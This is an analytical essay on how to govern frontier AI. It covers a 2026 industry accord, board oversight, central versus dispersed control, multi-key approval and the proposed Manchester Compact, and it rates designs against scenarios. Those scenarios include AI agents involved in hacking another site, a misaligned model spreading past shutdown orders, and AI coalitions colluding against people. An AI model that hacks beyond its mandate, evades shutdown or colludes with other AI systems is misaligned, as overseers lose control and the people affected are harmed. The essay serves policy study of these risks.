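The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord of September 2026, tests whether the six companies that signed it can restrain themselves without compulsion. The companies promise "robust internal controls" to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and they promise to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. An "independent external auditor" will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will evaluate the reports. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify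 these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

These are sensible steps, and they cover internal models as well as the ones on sale. But the final check is the company's own board, and boards have a mixed record. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they depended on people who would not accept the decision.

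Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission could matter because the commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, which could give a voluntary commitment some legal force.

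Events before the signing give little reason for confidence in internal controls. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its AI agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI now faces a class action in California over the breach, whose plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A court can award damages without the company's consent, so lawsuits may discipline developers more than the accord does, at least when someone harmed can sue.

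Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its defenders can fairly say that two months is too short to judge it. METR's testing at OpenAI is not evidence that the accord works, because the testing began before anyone signed. Better evidence would be a company delaying a profitable model because its auditor objected, or an auditor publishing a finding the company wanted to suppress.

Audits could be less reliable when a company chooses its own auditor. Suppose five firms are qualified, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving controls that don't work. If a public body assigns the auditor, the chance of a false approval is 20 per cent. If the company can consult all five firms privately and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 67 per cent.

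## Designs that centralise some functions and disperse others

Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours point out that it can also make it easier for government officials to do so. Several writers have therefore proposed dividing the functions of oversight between a central body and many other institutions.

### Anchors and engines

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, model their design on the founding of the United States. Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong central government because he feared the country would fracture without one, while Thomas Jefferson wanted to disperse power to protect liberty. The constitution made room for both. For AI, they propose central functions as "anchors of stability" and distributed ones as "engines of aspiration" (the capacity to innovate and flourish).

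The central layer has four main mechanisms. Anyone who deploys an influential AI system would owe the people it affects a duty like the one company directors owe shareholders. Independent oversight bodies could demand evidence and punish violations. The law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. The state would build public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens didn't depend entirely on companies.

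In the distributed layer, communities could veto the local use of an AI system after an assessment of its effects. Open-source, public and private developers would compete with one another. People could override AI in high-stakes matters, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it.

None of the centralised functions clearly lets anyone stop a dangerous model before its developer uses it, which is the power that supporters of centralised oversight want most. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do allow for temporary centralisation when AI advances fast enough to create systemic risks. They suggest that measurable triggers, such as a level of market concentration, could signal when to intervene. But whoever measures these triggers and decides when the emergency is over may hold the most important power in the design.

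They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They propose keeping the central bodies small and giving them high authority. This should make the bodies faster, but it also makes them easier to capture.

### Does the design assume its conclusion?

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues judge a society by its aspiration and its stability, which gives four possible conditions.

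| | Low aspiration | High aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | "Surviving not Thriving": order, but concentrated power and little innovation | "High Potential": broad opportunity, balanced power and working safeguards |
| Low stability | "Fragile Collapse": severe imbalances of power, low trust and little opportunity | "Creative Chaos": many ideas and much freedom, but a risk of collapse |

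The proposal's goal is for every society to reach "High Potential" and stay there. A society that is merely surviving should make room for aspiration, a chaotic one should build more structure, and a collapsing one needs emergency measures first.

Their definition of stability as "balanced power between dynamic actors" is a problem because it includes possible causes of stability. It requires that no actor has too much power, that the actors can check one another, and that the system absorbs shocks without collapsing. The first two conditions are possible reasons why a society might hold together, and only the third describes how well it does.

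Suppose researchers scored each condition from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. A country under one authority might score 0.1 for shared power, 0.1 for mutual checks and 1 for absorbing shocks, an average of 0.4. A country with well-balanced institutions that collapsed in its first crisis might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0, an average of 0.6, and so would count as more stable than the first.

So the definition assumes much of the conclusion, because it counts a centralised society as unstable even if it never has a crisis it can't handle. It also conflicts with the matrix, which puts concentrated power in a box marked "high stability". The definition is fairly easy to fix. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest tracking both market concentration and volatility during shocks. Researchers could keep the two measures separate and test whether less concentrated societies are less volatile.

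### The narrow corridor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare "High Potential" to the "narrow corridor" described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in their 2019 book of that name. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and roughly matched. If the state is much stronger, it becomes a "Despotic Leviathan". If it is too weak to enforce any law, people live under an "Absent Leviathan", at the mercy of one another. The corridor lies between the two, where a "Shackled Leviathan" can keep order but society can restrain it. Inside the corridor, competition between the state and society makes both stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

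This theory is easier to test than the matrix, because it treats the power of state and society as causes and liberty as the result. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score countries on both kinds of power over time. The United Kingdom stays in the corridor throughout, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with low scores of about 3.2 for both state and society. These results match the book well, but they are weak support for the theory, because the models were probably trained on the book and discussions of it. The paper's account of Congolese history also looks wrong. It describes state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu seized power in 1965.

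Powerful AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect it to help states watch and control their citizens, but they worry that private groups with AGI could become too strong for any state to govern. Restraining only the government may therefore solve the first problem but worsen the second. On this view, whenever a regulator gains a new power over AI, the courts, legislature and public should gain the means to check how it uses that power.

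Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more confident that existing institutions can adapt. They note that Karl Marx correctly identified several harmful effects of industrialisation but wrongly predicted a crisis that would require a different kind of society. Instead, markets created new jobs and democracies built welfare states. This precedent is less reassuring for AI because nineteenth-century workers had the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear AI will remove. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy may need radical changes, for instance because AI voters would be easy to copy.

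One proposed design is a civilisation with many levels of government, in which broader levels require less of their members. This suits schools and taxes, but for dangers that spread, such as engineered pathogens, the broadest level needs strict rules, but only about very few things.

### Spreading AI or spreading control over it

Power over AI can be dispersed by giving many people their own powerful systems, or by giving many people shared control of a few powerful systems. One reader of the overview by 80,000 Hours argued for shared control. The reader's argument was that if AI makes cheap weapons that defenders can't stop, somebody must have enough power to prevent the most capable systems from spreading. In the reader's view, the useful question is then how to give more people a say over those systems.

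Another participant agreed that some concentration of power, perhaps a lot, was probably necessary, but suggested distributing power while building up defences. That could work if no group's AI was far better than the rest. The reader replied that the defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could design with few resources. If there were 20 such weapons, and an independent 95 per cent chance of a good defence against each, the chance of having good defences against all of them would be only 36 per cent. Deterrence would also become less reliable as the number of armed groups grew. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because a government can release the model later if it proves safe but can't recall copies that people already have.

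The argument is strong if such weapons are coming, but it doesn't show that they are. It also supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one, because the reader conceded that each new defence would raise the level of AI people could safely share. Another reader preferred to ban superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. That would postpone the question of who controls such systems, but somebody would have to enforce the ban.

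### Devices for sharing control

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the many points at which somebody can refuse. All of these depend on a plotter needing other people. If AI removes that need, designers will have to build the points of refusal into the systems themselves.

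One design requires several keyholders to approve a dangerous action, such as changing the goals of a military AI system. Suppose any three of five keyholders can approve it, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing. The chance of a wrongful approval is then 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would cut this to 0.001 per cent, but if each also had an independent 10 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency, they would be unable to approve a needed action in 41 per cent of emergencies. The keys protect much less if a plotter already controls some of them. If the president controls two of the five under the three-key rule, he has a 27 per cent chance of getting the one further approval he needs. Requiring keys also doesn't stop someone from running a stolen copy of the model on other machines.

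Dividing the power to appoint an oversight board is meant to prevent any one person or group from controlling it. If a president fills one seat a year on a nine-member board, he will have chosen eight of the nine members by the end of two four-year terms. If the president, the legislature and the courts each fill three seats, he chooses only three, but his party may choose six if it controls the legislature. Even a board with well-divided appointments can lose its independence if one company supplies all its AI advisers, as in the fictional council that Apex captured.

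Emergency powers can be set to expire unless the government wins a vote to renew them, so its opponents don't need to win a vote to end them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want automatic expiry for AI systems that governments introduce in a crisis, along with independent boards that can withdraw permission early. Expiry dates usually fail because renewal becomes routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. If a legislature has a 90 per cent chance of renewing a power each year, the power has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. If the yearly chance is 99 per cent, the chance of surviving ten rises to 90 per cent.

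South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew over time. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend it once, but any further extension requires 60 per cent. In 2020, however, the government dealt with Covid-19 under a disaster law instead, and a minister extended those powers month by month for about two years. An expiry rule for AI would therefore have to cover every law that a government could use for the same purpose. It would also need to specify what happens to the data the government collected and the models it built, since they will still exist when the legal power lapses.

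Hadshar suggested giving legislatures and courts the same AI as the executive. 80,000 Hours suggests also giving auditors access when general release would be too dangerous, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But equal access is of little use without comparable computing power, and every extra site gives thieves another target. The executive might also be able to classify a court's AI findings as secret.

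All these devices are open to the common failure that Rost describes, because people have to understand what they are approving, renewing or reviewing.

### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent attempt at an international minimum is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Burnham set out the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

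*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will help other countries with its expertise.

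Under this plan, countries would share some principles and standards, but each would keep its own laws and regulators. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly recommend that countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights without making all their rules the same. Britain has not proposed a world regulator or a penalty for breaking the compact. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. But it includes the United States and China, and any agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

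The central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This addresses misaligned AI but doesn't specify how many humans should have control. A dictator whose AI obeyed him perfectly would satisfy it. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which would exclude such a dictator, but several G20 members don't have freely elected governments and are unlikely to agree to that.

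Timing is another problem. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Yet Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). With a domestic law, Britain could at least test the standards on companies operating there while it negotiates.

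### Three designs against four dangers

The table compares three designs. Under "one authority", a single body has the final say over all AI and runs the strongest systems itself. Under "dispersed power", there are many developers, regulators and courts, and none of them can stop everyone. Under a "central minimum", one body can inspect any powerful model, including unreleased ones, block its use and order a shutdown, but it builds no AI. Several institutions appoint its members, courts can overturn its orders, and its emergency powers expire. Everything else stays dispersed. (Because other institutions can overrule the central body, this is polycentric governance and not centralised oversight.)

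The ratings are judgements, and they assume that a central body's orders apply in every country with large data centres, which would not be true under the Manchester Compact.

| Danger | One authority | Dispersed power | Central minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model spreads | Mixed: it can shut down every data centre, but if its own model is the one spreading, nobody else has AI good enough to help | Mixed: other developers' models can hunt for copies, but one operator who won't shut down gives the model somewhere to run | Good: one body orders the shutdown, and independent developers help find the remaining copies |
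| A small group misuses AI | Good: few people can reach a dangerous model | Poor: the group needs only one careless developer | Fairly good: the body blocks the most dangerous models, but several developers still hold copies that the group could steal |
| A head of government seizes power | Poor: whoever captures the authority gets all the strongest AI | Fairly good: courts, regions and companies can refuse to help, though an automated army may not need them | Mixed: those institutions survive, but a president who captured the body could shut down companies that opposed him |
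| A company outgrows its state | Mixed: it can stop the company early, unless it depends on that company's AI | Poor: rivals restrain the company only while they keep up, and antitrust cases take years | Fairly good: inspectors can see the company's lead growing and the body can halt its work, if it acts in time |

The spreading model shows most clearly why some power to stop everyone is useful. If 50 operators each have an independent 95 per cent chance of shutting down when asked, the chance that all 50 do so is about 8 per cent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes another defence, an "AI Leviathan", in which AI systems with different goals cooperate against any that turn malicious. The coalition could act faster than human officials, but it might collude against people or concentrate power in itself. It might also fail to recognise a malicious system if its members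 all shared a blind spot.

Acting early matters most when the threat is a company. 80,000 Hours describe how a company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the rest of the world, though they list this as speculative. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of world income and doubles its income every year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. After three years it has only about 7 per cent, and a large state could still tax it or break it up. After seven years it earns about as much as everyone else combined, and after fourteen it has 99 per cent. The central minimum deserves its rating only if inspectors raise the alarm in the first few years and officials listen, even though the company's taxes may by then fund much of the government.

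The central minimum is the only design without a rating of "poor", but this is partly because its ratings are based on it staying a minimum. Each crisis will give officials a reason to expand it. If each crisis has a 10 per cent chance of permanently turning it into a full authority, it is more likely than not to have become one after seven crises. Companies will try to weaken it, and if they succeed to the point that it can no longer order a shutdown, the design will be no better than dispersed power at stopping a small group or a runaway company.
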